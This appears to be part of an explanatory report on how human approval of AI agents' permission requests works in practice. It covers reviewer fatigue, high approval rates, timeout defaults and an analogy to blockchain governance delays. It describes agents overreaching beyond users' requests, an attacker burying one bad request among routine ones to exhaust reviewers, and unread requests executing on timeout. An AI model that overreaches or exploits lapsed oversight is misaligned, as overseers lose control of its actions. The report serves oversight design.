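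Systems with similar accuracy can also need different shares of their work reviewed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. At 200 actions an hour, that is about 78 reviews for the first and 59 for the second, so a team that can do 60 an hour would keep up with only the second system.

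An agent can also affect the timing and number of requests without anyone intending it. If it works around the clock for a team on duty eight hours a day, it files two thirds of its requests when nobody is there. If unanswered requests are carried out automatically after five minutes, nearly all of those go through unread, even if the team could easily handle the total. If the agent splits its work into twice as many steps, it files 200 requests an hour instead of 100. Reviewers still answer 60, so the share that times out rises from 40% to 70%.

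Pausing the timer outside working hours would solve the first problem, much as tolling does for permits. A cap on pending requests would help with the second, because the agent would have to wait for answers before filing more.

Reviewers also tire, so even answered requests may get little attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who catches everything up to a set number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer could handle 50 requests before tiring, the safest policy sent 72% of actions for review and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

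Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one bad request behind 50 routine ones. If the software sends 88% of the routine requests for review, the reviewer has read 44 before the bad one arrives. A reviewer who starts tiring after 25 requests misses it about 40% of the time. If the software sends only 26% of the routine requests, the reviewer hasn't started tiring and catches it. These results depend on an assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people.

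### How carefully people review agents' requests

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do read some of what it shows them.

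Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than a developer with a real project. That explains the fall during a session less well, since the environment stayed the same.

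People outside the software industry did better, but still not well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the ones that overreached. They averaged 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per decision.

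Another group in Yan's experiment first wrote standing rules, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Fewer prompts didn't make them more careful, though the comparison is imperfect because Yan later recruited extra participants for this group alone.

Better information helps reviewers but takes time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. In one scenario, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals, but the harmless-looking file it asks to send contains the raw invoices.

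People shown a plain prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16.3 seconds. When the screen repeated the user's original instructions and explained what the action would do in light of earlier steps, they approved 24.2% and took 33.2 seconds. They also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

When the queue is full, the default determines whether that extra care improves safety. Suppose one reviewer, working at these median speeds, receives 200 requests an hour. With the plain prompt, the reviewer gets through all 200 and approves 55% of the unsafe ones. With the fuller screen, the reviewer gets through about 108, or 54%. Under lapse into execution, the other 46% run unread, so 59% of the unsafe requests go through, slightly more than with the plain prompt. Under lapse into cancellation, 13% do.

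*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found similar habits in real work. It examined 11,429 reviews that 400 people made over seven months of code AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest work. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the change. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that reviewers' behavior shifted, but it did not find that the language of their reviews deteriorated.

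In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. With a one-hour time limit on review, well over half of those submissions would have lapsed.

Developers also admit that they don't always read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they have become less careful over time. One developer with a delivery due in three hours said, "I'm not going to read anything."

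A timer also puts pressure on reviewers, but there is little direct evidence of how this affects them. The closest experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), tested how AI advice affects specialists who examine tissue samples. Time pressure didn't make them follow wrong advice more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. Agno gives developers the expiry time so that they can show reviewers a countdown, but nobody seems to have tested whether a countdown leads to quick approvals, quick refusals or more careful use of the time.

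Nobody appears to have measured the effect of timeout defaults directly either. The studies above record what people answered, and none compares teams whose agents go ahead when a request goes unanswered with teams whose unanswered requests expire. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) sorts approval systems by six design features, but what happens when a request times out isn't one of them.

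A company could run the experiment cheaply by randomly assigning the two defaults to similar teams. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests useful measures, including response times, rejection rates, results on test requests that contain a deliberate error, and what the agent does during a delay. Refusals in the last seconds before expiry would indicate defensive denials. These could be common when expired requests are executed automatically, since a reviewer with 40 requests left can refuse them all in a minute or two.

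### Blockchain votes that wait before they take effect

Some financial services run as programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and people who hold the service's tokens vote on changes to it. Many of these services make an approved change wait for a fixed time before it runs. On Compound, a lending service, the wait is two days. After that, anyone can trigger the change, and the delay no longer protects objectors who have stayed silent. If nobody triggers the change within a further 14 days, it expires.

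The delay worked in July 2024. Token holders narrowly approved a proposal to move 499,000 of the service's tokens, then worth about $24 million, into an investment vault run by a group that included a large holder. Critics called it an attempt to take the community's money. During the two-day wait, the two sides negotiated a different plan for rewarding token holders, and the proposer cancelled the transfer.

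The two-day wait failed as a safeguard in September 2021. Holders had approved an update to the way Compound distributes its tokens, and nobody noticed an error in the code before the update took effect. The program then began giving some users far too many tokens, putting tens of millions of dollars at risk. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch off the distribution and that any fix needed about seven days to go through the voting process. The rule meant to protect users from bad changes therefore also delayed the repair.

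The objectors in 2024 knew what they wanted to stop before the two days began, while people in 2021 had the same two days but no warning that anything was wrong. A timer on an agent's request is similarly of limited use if the prompt hides the problem from the reviewer, as with the invoice file in Hossain and colleagues' study. The 2021 case also suggests that a service should let someone stop an action immediately, even if starting one requires a wait.

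### Should silence let an agent proceed?

The usual argument for executing an action when its approval request times out is that work otherwise stalls. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that frequent approval requests prevent a developer from starting a large task and walking away. A reviewer who never answers can hold up harmless work indefinitely. For actions that can tolerate it, HiveMQ suggests executing after a short time limit as one way to keep factory agents running overnight. In an emergency such as the failed quality check, waiting may be the most harmful option.

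A strict default may also lead people to turn approval off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had switched to automatic approval. Letting a few low-risk requests run when they time out is safer than turning approval off, because people can still see and stop them.

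The argument against deemed approval is that an unanswered request often means nobody saw it. A company that lets such requests run has less human oversight than its settings suggest, and its records may make it look as if someone approved them. The risk also grows when the agent is busiest or the office is empty, because more requests lapse then. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that people who rely on agents gradually lose the skills they need to supervise them. If so, reviewers may take longer to judge difficult requests and let more of them lapse.

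Cancellation is the better general default, because an agent can usually ask again easily. Execution makes sense for actions that someone can easily undo and for emergency stops that the team has approved in advance. If nobody is available to answer, a timer serves no purpose, and the software should refuse at once and give the reason. Joshi recommends this for unattended work. Similarly, Claude Code ends the process when its automatic checker has blocked an agent repeatedly and there is no person to ask.

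An automatic checker avoids most timeouts by answering immediately, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic's earlier post reported that its checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Requests for these changes most need a named reviewer on duty, a second person to call, and cancellation if neither answers.
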